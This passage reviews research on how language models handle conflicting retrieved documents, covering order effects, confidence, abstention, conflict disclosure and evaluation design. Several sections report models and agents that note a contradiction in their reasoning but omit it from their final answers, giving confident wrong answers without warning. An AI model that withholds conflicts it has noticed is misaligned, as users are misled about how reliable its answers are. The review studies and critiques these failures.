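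Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, provide better evidence about individual answers, but from a different kind of model. They tested Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that scores a list of options instead of writing text. They reordered the options, not documents, in 951 questions, and 25.8% of the answers changed in at least one order. When they divided the questions into thirds by confidence, 54% of answers changed in the lowest third, 16% in the middle and 8% in the highest. The lowest third contained about 70% of the unstable answers, so low confidence was a useful but incomplete warning for Laya.

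*Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) provides some evidence about verbal confidence in the strongest models. The researchers gave seven models medical questions with the evidence in three parts, and asked for a confidence after each part. They compared the doubt each model expressed at the end (1 minus the confidence) with its flip rate, the share of questions whose answers changed across six orders of the evidence. The flip rate exceeded this doubt by 8.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the seven, and by 62.1 for ChatGPT 5.4-mini.

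Paruchuri and colleagues describe the models as overconfident relative to their own instability. But confidence is an estimate of whether an answer is right, so even a perfectly calibrated model can have a flip rate higher than its expressed doubt. The invented unstable model expresses 20% doubt and flips on 40% of questions. Trying more orders also tends to raise the flip rate without making the answers less accurate. So the result shows that readers can't infer an answer's stability from its stated confidence, but not that the confidence was wrong about accuracy.

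### A score for deciding when to abstain

Since confidence was a poor guide to which answers were safe, Han and colleagues built a conflict-aware abstention score:

score = (1 − α) × c − α × r

Here c is the model's confidence and r is a detector's estimate of the probability that the answer is "confidently wrong" (wrong with confidence above 0.7). The weight α was 0.5 in the main tests. An answer with confidence 0.95 and r of 0.70 scores 0.125, while one with confidence 0.80 and r of 0.10 scores 0.35. A system that answers the highest-scoring questions first would therefore give the less confident answer before the more confident one.

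The detector is a logistic regression that takes as input the model's confidence, related measures, and embeddings of the question and the pages. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Han and colleagues trained a separate detector for each condition on 80% of the items and tested it on the rest. For the two hardest conditions, the table gives the accuracy of the answers the system did not withhold, averaged over the six models.

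| Target coverage | Incorrect page only: confidence | Incorrect page only: new score | Incorrect page first: confidence | Incorrect page first: new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 77.6% | 88.0% |
| 25% | 39.2% | 72.6% | 79.7% | 94.1% |

When models were given only the incorrect page, abstaining on the least confident answers did not improve accuracy. The new score raised it substantially, mostly because of the detector. When the incorrect page came first, confidence also contributed, and the detector alone gave 5.4 of the 14.4 points gained at 25% coverage.

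Some of these comparisons are uneven because the two methods kept different shares of the answers. At the 25% target with the incorrect page first, the confidence threshold kept 73.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers, while the new score kept 22.3%. The threshold probably kept so many because many of this model's confidences were tied near 1, and no threshold could separate them. Among the four models whose coverage nearly matched under the two methods, the average gain was still about 13 points.

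A more serious problem is that the 920 items contain only 81 different questions, or about 11 pairs of pages for each. Han and colleagues describe an 80/20 split but do not mention keeping all the pairs for a question in the same part. If they split the items at random, nearly every test question also appeared in training with other pages. The detector could then have learned which questions a model tends to get wrong, which would not help with a new question.

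The score also has to be trained on answers from the same condition that are labeled right or wrong. Han and colleagues tried a substitute that needs no labels from the target condition. It marks an answer as risky if the model's confidence is more than 0.3 lower than it was with the correct page alone. The table shows each signal's AUROC, which measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

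| Signal | Incorrect page only | Both, incorrect page first |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.478 | 0.655 |
| Detector trained on labels from the same condition | 0.718 | 0.725 |
| Detector trained on the drop in confidence | 0.460 | 0.581 |

The substitute did worse than confidence alone because a model often stays confident when a false page changes its answer. On the cholesterol question, Qwen3-8B's confidence was 0.997 with the correct page. When the incorrect page came first, it wrongly answered "no" with a confidence of 1.000. Its confidence had not dropped, so the rule would mark this answer as safe.

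A system in real use would also need to choose the detector for the right condition, but it would have no information on whether all its pages are wrong, or which of two contradictory pages is correct.

### How far the results generalise

The format of the test may exaggerate the effect of order. The prompt tells the model to rely on the context and answer only YES or NO, although the two pages support opposite answers. A model that follows these instructions strictly cannot use its own knowledge to decide between the pages or reply that they disagree, so something arbitrary, such as their order, might determine the answer. A prompt that allowed the model to use its own knowledge might produce fewer flips. But the format does not justify the model's confidence. If the pages are evenly matched, its probability of "yes" should be close to 0.50 in both orders, not close to 1 in one and 0 in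 the other.

The pages average more than 2,000 words, so the models might lose track of one page in a long prompt, but order also matters in much shorter prompts. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama and Qwen models five retrieved documents, including one with the answer, in a prompt of under 1,000 tokens. The answers varied substantially across the 120 possible orders, even when the document with the answer always came first.

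Han and colleagues tested six small models and switched off the reasoning mode of the two that use it by default, so that they could read the probability of YES or NO directly. Larger models can also be sensitive to document order. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of HealthContradict, GPT-4o scored 94.5% with the correct page first and 81.1% with the incorrect page first, so at least 13.4% of its answers must have changed with the order. The direction of the effect also varies between models. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with the correct page second (68.5%) than with it first (66.0%).

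Paruchuri and colleagues provide the best evidence on stronger models that reason before answering. In May 2026, they tested 18 models on each question with the documents in six different orders. They counted a flip if any order changed the answer.

| Model | Flip rate when reordering passages | Flip rate when reordering ranked documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1 | 13% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% | 11% |
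| ChatGPT 5.5 | 23% | 26% |
| Average of all 18 | 41% | 26% |

These rates are not directly comparable with Han and colleagues', because six orders give an answer more chances to change than two. The test sets also mostly contain irrelevant passages rather than deliberate contradictions. Some of the flips are also unrelated to order. On medical questions, Gemini-Pro 3.1 gave different answers 11% of the time when Paruchuri and colleagues repeated the same order six times, compared with 20% when they changed it. Han and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it reads the probabilities directly instead of sampling an answer.

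Reasoning for longer helped on hard questions. When Paruchuri and colleagues raised Gemini-Pro 3.1's reasoning limit from about 1,000 to 24,000 tokens, its flip rate on the medical questions fell from 41% to 28%. On easier questions, the flip rate was already near 10% and hardly changed. So stronger models with reasoning still depend on order, but less. Paruchuri and colleagues measured only the confidence that models state, so their results don't show whether these models' internal probabilities would be as extreme as Qwen3-8B's.

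### Averaging over orders

If confidence in a single order does not reveal instability, a system can run the model in both orders and average the probabilities:

average P(yes) = (P(yes) in one order + P(yes) in the other) / 2

For Qwen3-8B on the cholesterol question, averaging the probability of "yes" across the two document orders gives almost exactly 0.50. This is an appropriate level of doubt, since the model gave opposite, near-certain answers in the two orders. Averaging the log odds instead would give "yes" a probability of 0.09, because the model's score for "no" was more extreme than its score for "yes". Averaging the probabilities is therefore better for showing order effects as uncertainty.

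For the invented unstable model, averaging gives the 40 flipped questions a confidence of 0.50 and leaves the other 60 at 0.80. If the system abstains on the 40, every answer it gives is right. If it instead breaks the 40 ties by tossing a coin, its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better than before, with AUROC rising from 0.50 to 0.88. Its calibration gets worse, with ECE rising from 0 to 0.12, because the 60 stable answers are all right and a confidence of 0.80 is too low for them. Averaging does not help the overconfident model, which makes the same mistakes at 0.99 confidence in both orders.

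Han and colleagues did not test averaging, but their figures show what would happen if a system abstained whenever the two orders gave different answers. The six models would answer about 81% of items and get about 83% of those right, compared with 77% if they answered every item with the pages in random order. With the incorrect page first, using the trained abstention score gave 79.6% accuracy on slightly fewer items. This comparison is rough because the score was tested on only a fifth of the items, but checking a second order seems to do at least as well at similar coverage and needs no labelled data. Checking would not help when the correct page already comes first, where accuracy is 82.5% without abstaining. About 17% of the remaining answers would be wrong in both orders.

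Paruchuri and colleagues found smaller gains when they tried such a check on two Gemini models. Abstaining when two runs disagreed raised accuracy from 62.9% to 64.8% and left 80% of questions answered. On most text tasks, the check caught between 47% and 80% of the questions whose answers changed across six orders. A majority vote over three orders also gave 64.8%, and a vote over six gave 64.0%. Even choosing the best order with hindsight reached only 67.4%, so most errors had little to do with order. Similarly, Khan and L raised Laya's accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7% by combining its answers over several orders, which took about four times as much computation.

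Averaging a model's probabilities over different document orders can improve them without changing many answers. Chlon, Karim and Awada (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, averaged yes/no probabilities over 16 orders of the evidence for 3,059 items. This reduced log loss by 0.104 for Qwen2-7B and by 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B. Log loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer, so lower is better.

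When an answer's probability differs between document orders, averaging the probabilities always gives a lower log loss than the average loss across the separate orders, whether or not the averaged probability is closer to the truth. If an answer has probability 0.99 in one order and 0.01 in the other, its average log loss is 2.31, but the log loss of the averaged probability is only 0.69. The same holds if the answer is false. Chlon and colleagues scored the answer the model preferred in the original order rather than the correct answer, so their figures measure how much the probabilities varied with order.

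*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports both accuracy and log loss on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each prompt contained eight worked examples, and Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were averaged over 16 orders of these examples. Log loss improved from 0.7235 to 0.7212, a small but statistically significant change. Accuracy went from 69.9% to 70.1%, which could easily be chance.

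Chlon and colleagues also propose a rule for using the variation to decide whether to answer. It compares an "information budget", calculated from the probabilities in the different orders, with the budget needed for a chosen level of reliability. They report that, in a test on 528 items, at most 0.7% of answers were hallucinations and the system abstained on 24% of items. But the rule needs a reference answer from a database, a calibrated checking program or some other source, and in this test the reference was the correct answer itself. The rule therefore does not solve the problem for a health question whose answer nobody has already checked. It can also lead a system to answer when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. If that probability is only 0.10 in every order, the budget is 2.30, which is above the 1.99 needed for 95% reliability, so the system would answer.

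Stable-RAG instead aims to remove the instability by training. It runs a model on all 120 orders of five documents and finds the main answers. If some are right and others wrong, training favors the most common right answer over the most common wrong one. If all are wrong and the documents do not contain the answer, training teaches the model to abstain. Across three sets of questions, this raised the share of responses containing the correct answer from 45.7% to about 52% for Llama 3 8B, and from 48.1% to between 50% and 51% for Qwen3-8B.

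Training a model to give the same answer in every order does not necessarily make it more accurate. Khan and L retrained Laya in two ways on the same questions. The first version saw the options in random order during training, and 7.2% of its answers still changed when the options were reordered. The second used a layout that gives every option the same position, and only 0.5% changed. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 86.3% and 86.0%. About 14% of the second version's answers were still wrong, but reordering the options would reveal almost none of these errors.

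## Do models report the conflicts they notice?

A model that reads the two cholesterol pages could tell the user that they contradict each other. This would give the user a reason to check, and it doesn't require a second run or a confidence score. But the model has to detect the conflict first, and even then it may give a confident answer without mentioning it.

The classifiers trained on ContextConflict found signs of a conflict in a model's internal activations. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) had already shown that such signs can appear before the model answers. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but chat interfaces often hide this text. When it is hidden, the user doesn't learn of a conflict that the reasoning mentions but the answer leaves out.

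### False documents about familiar facts

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether each of five recent models tells the user when a document contradicts something the model knows. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers started with 150 exam questions on health, psychology and economics, and kept the 86 suitable ones that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without documents. Most failures to mention the conflict therefore cannot be explained by a model not knowing the right answer.

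For each question, a language model wrote a text supporting a plausible wrong answer, which was then turned into a LinkedIn post, an encyclopaedia-style article and a formal research paper. In one example, a young man has been stabbed in the chest, and his symptoms suggest fluid is pressing on his heart. The right next step is pericardiocentesis, which drains that fluid, but the false documents recommend thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. Each document came with a request to the model being tested. The low-stakes request was to expand someone's study notes with the document, and the high-stakes request was to update an emergency department's protocol.

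Luo and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which the model read an encyclopaedia-style false document, answered a multiple-choice question and justified its choice in two to four sentences. The test included questions from FaithEval and from Xie and colleagues' dataset. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the justification and the reasoning stated the conflict.

Only about a third of the justifications reported the conflict. The models chose the false answer more often than not, except on FaithEval, whose invented passages are easy to reject. Psychology documents, which the models flagged least often, also misled them most often.

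Luo and colleagues distinguish two errors that models make when they read a false document. In silent adoption, which was more common, the model follows the document without mentioning a conflict. In flagged adoption, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model mentions the conflict but follows the document anyway, which at least gives the user a reason to check the answer. If a model keeps the right answer but doesn't mention the conflict, the user may still use the false document elsewhere.

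In every model, flagging a conflict correlated with keeping the right answer. This does not show that flagging protects a model from error. A model that has rejected a document has to explain why its answer contradicts the document, so the rejection may cause the model to flag the conflict.

Luo and colleagues describe silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict, but they classified the answers using only the justifications. Gemini and the two open models, Qwen and DeepSeek, mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning than in their justifications. In some cases of silent adoption, then, the model probably registered the conflict but left it out of its justification. Claude, by contrast, flagged conflicts far more often in its justifications than in its reasoning.

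*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) found a similar gap when 12 open reasoning models followed a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, keywords related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning, and in 0.5%, only in the answer. Reasoning is much longer than an answer, so it is more likely to contain a keyword. But the share of cases with keywords only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, so leaving the hint out of the answer is not inevitable.

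### Errors that look plausible

In the realistic tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts most often. Sonnet refused more high-stakes requests than the other models, while GPT-5.4 usually did the task but corrected the false claim. Overall, the stakes made little difference to how often the models flagged conflicts. They were about as likely to add a warning to a hospital protocol as to a set of study notes.

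The plausibility of the document mattered much more. Luo and colleagues had the five models rate the encyclopaedia-style documents from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (in agreement with established knowledge), then averaged the ratings. In high-stakes tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones, and the rate declined for all five models. Users are therefore least likely to be warned about plausible errors, which are also the hardest for them to catch.

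Much of this decline may occur because models don't notice the conflict, rather than because they notice it and don't report it. A document gets the top rating when the models themselves judge its content to be true, and a model that judges a document true has no conflict to report. This is still a serious failure, because the same models could answer the underlying question correctly, but training them to be more open about the conflicts they notice would not fix it. In some cases, though, a model rated a document as fully plausible and then objected to it when asked to use it.

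### Agents that notice and do not tell

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search. It can come across a conflict early on and leave it out of an answer it gives many steps later. In *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), three scores track what happens to the conflict along the way:

Identify = 2PR / (P + R)

Solve = flagged runs with a new tool call afterwards and a clean finish / all flagged runs

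Escalate = wrong answers whose final message reports the uncertainty / all wrong answers in runs with a conflict

A run counts as flagged if, before its final message, the agent names a specific contradiction or a specific fact it could not find. P is the share of flagged runs that had a conflict, and R is the share of runs with a conflict that the agent flagged. GPT-5 judged both the flagging and the final messages. An attempt to settle the matter earns credit under Solve, whether or not it succeeds.

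To calculate P, the researchers needed runs without a conflict. For short factual questions, they gave the agent two contradictory passages in one run and two consistent passages in the matched control. For longer research tasks, they chose questions on which the underlying model firmly held a wrong belief that the evidence it found was likely to contradict. The controls for these tasks were different questions, on which the model was right or had no firm belief. Differences between the two groups may therefore come from the questions themselves.

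On the short questions, contradictory passages lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 58.4% to 3.2% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 65.0% to 4.0%. These scores are surprisingly low, since picking between the two passages at random would score about 50% if one of them were right. The scoring may have required more than picking the right passage, because the correctness judge was instructed to reject an answer that left out any of the listed reference answers.

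The next table shows the results on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching and calculation. It covers only questions where the model began with a wrong belief, except that Identify also uses the controls. All scores are percentages.

| Agent and model | Questions | Accuracy | Identify | Solve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolOrchestra, Nemotron 8B | 93 | 16.1 | 57.3 | 16.3 | 22.8 |
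| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 81.8 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 49 | 51.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Agent, Qwen3.5-9B | 11 | 63.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 13 | 53.8 | 11.8 | 50.0 | 16.7 |

Several of these figures are based on very few answers. Claude Code got nine of its 11 questions right, so its Escalate score of 50% means it reported uncertainty in one of its two wrong answers. GPT-5's result is more informative because it covers roughly 24 wrong answers, none of which came with a specific warning.

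The clearest case of noticing without reporting comes from BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. Claude Code answered 55.2% of 116 questions correctly and had an Identify score of 90.0%, but its Escalate score was 0. It gave the user about 52 wrong answers without a specific warning, although it had usually named a contradiction or a missing fact while working.

The answer format may explain some of this silence. These benchmarks ask for short final answers, and the judge automatically counts a bare name or number as reporting no uncertainty. An agent may also have replaced its original belief with what it found online and considered the question settled, so it had no uncertainty to report, even if the new answer was also wrong.

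Sun and colleagues conclude that agents notice problems early but fail to follow them up. They base this partly on the finding that relevant answers appear most often in the first 10% of a run. But this analysis counts any mention of the true answer or the model's original one, and an agent can mention an answer without recognising that anything contradicts it. The Identify score is better evidence, though it relies on difficult judgments. Three human annotators agreed on 76% of a sample chosen to include hard cases, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority on 70%.

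### Asking for humility

Sun and colleagues then added a paragraph to each agent's instructions, asking the agent to consider whether the evidence could support a different conclusion, to name any conflict, and to state any remaining uncertainty in its final answer. The table gives the percentages before and after this change for four of the agents on MoNaCo, whose questions require information from many documents.

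| Model | Escalate | Accuracy, wrong initial belief | Accuracy, controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 8B | 38.8 → 38.8 | 30.2 → 11.1 | 29.0 → 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9 → 60.8 | 8.3 → 3.7 | 14.0 → 7.8 |
| GPT-5 | 1.6 → 60.7 | 30.1 → 23.2 | 50.2 → 37.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7 → 44.9 | 26.9 → 25.9 | 42.4 → 29.5 |

Three of the four models reported uncertainty much more often, so their earlier failures to report it were not due to an inability to express it. The instruction also lowered accuracy for all four models, including by 6 to 19 percentage points on the control questions, which Sun and colleagues had not selected for a conflict.

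Nemotron lost the most accuracy without any increase in disclosure, which suggests that the loss is not simply a result of disclosing more. However, its Escalate score on GAIA was identical before and after, so the reported figures may contain an error.

The results were less consistent on other tasks. On BrowseComp, Claude Code's Escalate score rose only from 0 to 3.9%. On GAIA, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 76.9%, but that is three more right answers out of 13. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the differences in results between the original and modified instructions were statistically significant.

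### Reporting a conflict and acting on it

A model may tell the user about a conflict and still give bad advice. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, call this the monitoring-control gap. They wrote six conversations on health, technical safety, finance and the environment. Each has four turns: a general question, a follow-up, a request to reconcile the conflicting evidence, and a request for a recommendation. The system retrieved five more documents at every turn and kept the old ones. Some documents were misleading, and the researchers varied the turns in which these appeared.

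They measured how often the model acknowledged a contradiction in the third turn and how often it gave a dangerous recommendation in the fourth. They also tried telling the model it was allowed to express uncertainty.

| Model | Acknowledged the contradiction | Gave a dangerous recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B, with permission | 92% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% | 67% |
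| Qwen2.5-7B, with permission | 87% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with permission | 92% | 87% |

All three models acknowledged the contradiction more often when given permission, but dangerous advice became substantially less common only in Qwen2.5-7B and slightly more common in Llama. Within each of the four smallest models tested, responses that acknowledged the contradiction contained dangerous advice about as often as responses that did not.

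The percentages are unreliable. A small language model rated whether responses were dangerous, and in a calibration sample it rated 41% of them dangerous, while people rated 15% dangerous. It often misclassified discussions of risks as dangerous advice. The study measured acknowledgement by counting keywords, and "however" alone accounted for 41% to 68% of the hits. The user had also asked the model being tested to reconcile the evidence, so mentioning a disagreement was part of the task.

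Human labels support the main finding more convincingly. Yu and colleagues had two people label 450 pairs of responses. In each of the four smallest models, the rate of dangerous advice differed by at most 2.2 percentage points between responses that had acknowledged the contradiction and those that had not. The sample is too small to exclude a modest link. The human labels also confirmed that permission helped Qwen2.5-7B, whose share of dangerous recommendations fell from 15% to 8%. The experiment shows that acknowledging a contradiction can fail to improve advice, but because the models are old and small, it doesn't show how often this happens in today's best systems.

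*Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026), a newer study of models that reason about images, supports the same conclusion. Four open models received a hint that two clues in their own reasoning conflicted. They answered correctly 81.8% of the time when the right clue came last, but only 66.6% when the wrong one did. The researchers inspected 200 wrong answers given after such hints and found that the model had kept the wrong clue in 89 of them.

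Yu and colleagues' measure assumes that the user follows the recommendation. But a user who is warned of a contradiction can also check the sources, so the warning can be useful even when the model picks the wrong side. Its value then depends on whether it is informative.

### Routine hedging

If evaluations reward disclosure, a model can score well by adding a warning to every answer. Such warnings carry no information, and readers may learn to skip them. Cattan and colleagues also expect a model to leave out plain misinformation, so not every conflict should be reported.

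Bayes' theorem shows how much a warning is worth:

odds that an answer is wrong, given a warning = odds before the warning × (share of wrong answers with a warning / share of right answers with a warning)

If every answer carries a warning, the ratio is 1 and the reader learns nothing from the warnings. To estimate the ratio, a tester has to count warnings in cases that do not need one.

Pham and Tran did this for their system, which reports separately what the documents support and what the model knows. When the context was wrong and the system with Qwen still gave a wrong answer, it flagged a conflict 49.7% of the time, compared with 12.7% on clean contexts, a ratio of 3.9. With Llama, the rates were 38.3% and 14.2%, a ratio of 2.7. If Qwen's rates held for wrong and right answers in general, and 20% of all answers were wrong, a warning would raise the probability of an error from 20% to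 49%, and no warning would lower it to 13%.

Luo and colleagues also ran a control in which the documents supported the right answer. The models flagged conflicts much less often in this control, so they were not giving warnings regardless of what the documents said. They still raised some apparent false alarms, but a few of these may have been justified, because the generated documents could contain other mistakes.

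Sun and colleagues guard against routine hedging in two ways. An agent that reports a conflict in every run gets a lower Identify score, because its reports on the control runs count against it. The judge also requires a specific alternative or contradiction and gives no credit for phrases such as "please verify".

But the controls do not affect Escalate, because it covers only wrong answers in runs with a conflict. An agent that listed two named candidates at the end of every response would score 100%. GPT-5's increase from 1.6% to 60.7% on MoNaCo could therefore reflect better judgment about when to warn, or simply more warnings. Applying the same judge to right answers and to the controls would distinguish the two, and Sun and colleagues have released the records needed to do this.

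A separate detector could warn of conflicts in place of the answering model, but it would raise false alarms too. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested one on FEVER, a collection of claims paired with evidence. The detector wrongly reported a conflict for 11.3% of the pairs in which the evidence supported the claim, and for 30.7% of those in which the evidence did not settle it. It gave all its conflict verdicts a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99, so the system's threshold of 0.40 filtered none of them out.

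### Whether disclosure helps readers

Readers treat an answer without a hedge much like a confident one. In experiments in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on plain statements such as "The answer is (A)" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty. They could also learn to use hedges. When the system hedged only its wrong answers, after about 20 rounds most participants knew almost perfectly when to rely on it. Their accuracy was 66% when the system hedged too much, and rose to 98% once the hedges matched the errors.

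*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier, less encouraging experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made users less confident and less likely to accept an answer, without making them more accurate. These findings are compatible if a hedge helps only when it tends to accompany errors.

None of these hedges told the reader which sources disagreed. A closer parallel is *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), in which 308 people received difficult questions along with a chatbot's answers. Some explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanations were consistent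 and 69.7% when they were inconsistent. Their own accuracy rose from 16.7% with consistent explanations to 30.3% with inconsistent ones.

However, only three explanations contained inconsistencies, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. More importantly, none of the correct answers came with an inconsistent explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a visible contradiction would also have made readers less likely to accept correct answers.

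Disclosure should also be compared with giving readers the sources. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment, adding links to answers without explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Disclosure should produce the same pattern, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), some of the 80 participants read explanations of why a claim might be true and why it might be false. This made them less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but they did not do significantly better than participants who used a search engine.

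*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) offers a suitable design for directly testing disclosure of conflicts. Its participants judge claims using an AI verdict that is right or wrong and expressed with high or low certainty. They receive an explanation of the uncertainty, of the verdict, or neither, and they can open the evidence. A researcher could keep each answer the same and randomly add a generic hedge, a sentence that names the sources and states what each one claims, or nothing. The test would need both right and wrong answers, and both agreeing and conflicting evidence.

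It should also record whether people open the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who trusted the AI less used the evidence more, so a warning might work by sending readers to the sources. Or the warning might only make them distrust the answer, which would help when the answer is wrong but do harm when it is right.

Disclosure helps overall if

share of wrong answers × warning rate on them × accuracy gained > share of right answers × warning rate on them × accuracy lost

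where the gain and loss are the changes in readers' accuracy when they see a warning. Suppose that a warning about conflicting sources helped readers as much as the inconsistent explanations seemed to, by 13.6 percentage points on wrong answers, and that the system is right 80% of the time. If it warned equally often about right and wrong answers, the warnings would help only if they cost readers less than 3.4 points on the right ones. If it warned 3.9 times as often about wrong answers, as Pham and Tran's figures suggest is possible, readers could lose up to 13 points on the right answers that carried a warning before disclosure did more harm than good.

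## What an evaluation should measure

HealthContradict can show that a model's answer depends on page order. It accepts only "yes" or "no", so it cannot show whether the model would warn a user that the pages disagree. Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark that rewards suitable warnings, but they did not measure confidence. To be useful under every view of contradiction, a test has to present each question under several conditions and should record the model's answer, confidence and any warning in each condition.

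### The conditions a test needs

| What the model reads | What the tester learns |
|---|---|
| No document | What the model answers from memory, and how confidently |
| A page supporting the right answer | Whether the model corrects a wrong answer |
| A page contradicting the right answer | Whether it keeps a right answer, and how far its confidence falls |
| Both pages, supporting page first | How it responds to a conflict |
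| Both pages, contradicting page first | Whether order changes the answer or the confidence |
| Two supporting pages of the same total length | How much of the response to a conflict comes from the extra text |

Han and colleagues ran the first five conditions but not the last. When they added an incorrect page after a correct one, average confidence fell by 0.048, but the prompt also grew by about 2,300 words. Without a comparison that used two agreeing pages, nobody can tell how much of the fall the contradiction caused.

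*Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (Leyva-Vázquez, Matheu Pérez and Smarandache, 2026) shows how misleading a test without this control can be. The researchers measured how strongly the intermediate layers of Qwen3.5-4B favoured words such as "false" and "wrong". When one source asserted a true claim and a weaker source denied it, these words became thousands of times more probable than they were after plain factual prompts. When the researchers kept the wording but had the weaker source agree, the words still became hundreds of times more probable, because a prompt ending "Therefore, the claim that ... is" invites a verdict whatever the sources say. The balance between "false" words and "true" words passed the control, pointing the right way for 18 of 20 conflicting prompts and 17 of 20 agreeing ones. The study used one small model and few prompts, but the control took almost no extra work.

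An agreeing page should itself raise the model's confidence. To measure the effect of the extra text alone, an evaluation can add an irrelevant page of the same length, which should leave the confidence unchanged.

The test also needs pages that discuss the topic without settling the question. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined models that judge claims against evidence and may answer that the evidence conflicts or is insufficient. On one of its datasets, three of the four models wrongly picked a side more often when the evidence was insufficient than when it conflicted, and the fourth did so equally often. A tester who used only conflicting evidence would have blamed the conflict for errors that came from a general tendency to pick a side.

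The pages have to contradict each other on the same point. The cholesterol pages might not, since the second may be about LDL only. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, requires each question to have one right answer and each false document to give a different value for the same thing over the same period. The truthful documents stay the same whether or not the false one is present. The evaluation must also hide from the tested system which condition it is in. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), which tests conflicts between Chinese and English documents, hides both the condition and each document's role from the systems it compares.

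Sources should vary in reliability and come with accurate records, so that a model cannot get a perfect score by ignoring every contrary page. Position and repetition should vary independently of reliability. Kurfali and Östling placed three mutually exclusive statements in long documents and found that models favoured repeated and recent ones. If the most reliable source also came last, a model might choose it for its position and appear to be judging reliability.

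An evaluation should include some questions with no settled answer, such as "Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique?" A model that always picks a side will get these wrong. The balance of the evidence should also vary on these questions, because it can affect whether a model abstains. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on questions that cannot be answered. GPT-4o-mini correctly abstained on 91.1% of them when all the search results counted against answering, but on only 18.0% when all the results pointed towards an answer. The other five models showed the same pattern. A yes/no format is too narrow for questions like these. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, list it among the weaknesses of existing benchmarks, along with synthetic data and unverified automatic labels.

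### Why pooled results mislead

Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.80 for every answer. It is right 100% of the time when it reads a supporting page and 60% of the time when it reads a contradicting one, and the test has equal numbers of each. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the pooled ECE is 0. But the model's confidence is 0.20 too low with supporting pages and 0.20 too high with contradicting ones, and a user whose search program finds a contradicting page gets no warning. If the model reported 1.00 and 0.60 instead, the pooled ECE would still be 0, but AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.81.

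Pooled results also depend on the mix of correct and incorrect pages the tester chose. In Han and colleagues' tests, average accuracy was 91.6% with the correct page and 42.5% with the incorrect one. Pooled accuracy would be 67% with an equal mix and 87% with nine correct pages for every incorrect one. A developer who has the separate figures can weight them to match what their own search program finds. The signed gap (average confidence minus accuracy) can be weighted the same way, but ECE can't, because it discards the direction of the error.

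Lin and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in a real agent. They propose a protocol for evaluating an agent's confidence at each step of a task, not only at the end. In one experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 multi-step questions in at most six steps each. At every step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. The calibration error over all 954 statements was 0.125, but confidence was 0.17 too low at the first step and 0.32 too high at the sixth. Applying the same correction at every step cut the pooled error to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at late steps almost unchanged.

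Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had the same problem. It answered more of the same questions correctly (71.7%, against 65.7%), but its pooled error was 0.248 and it was overconfident at every step.

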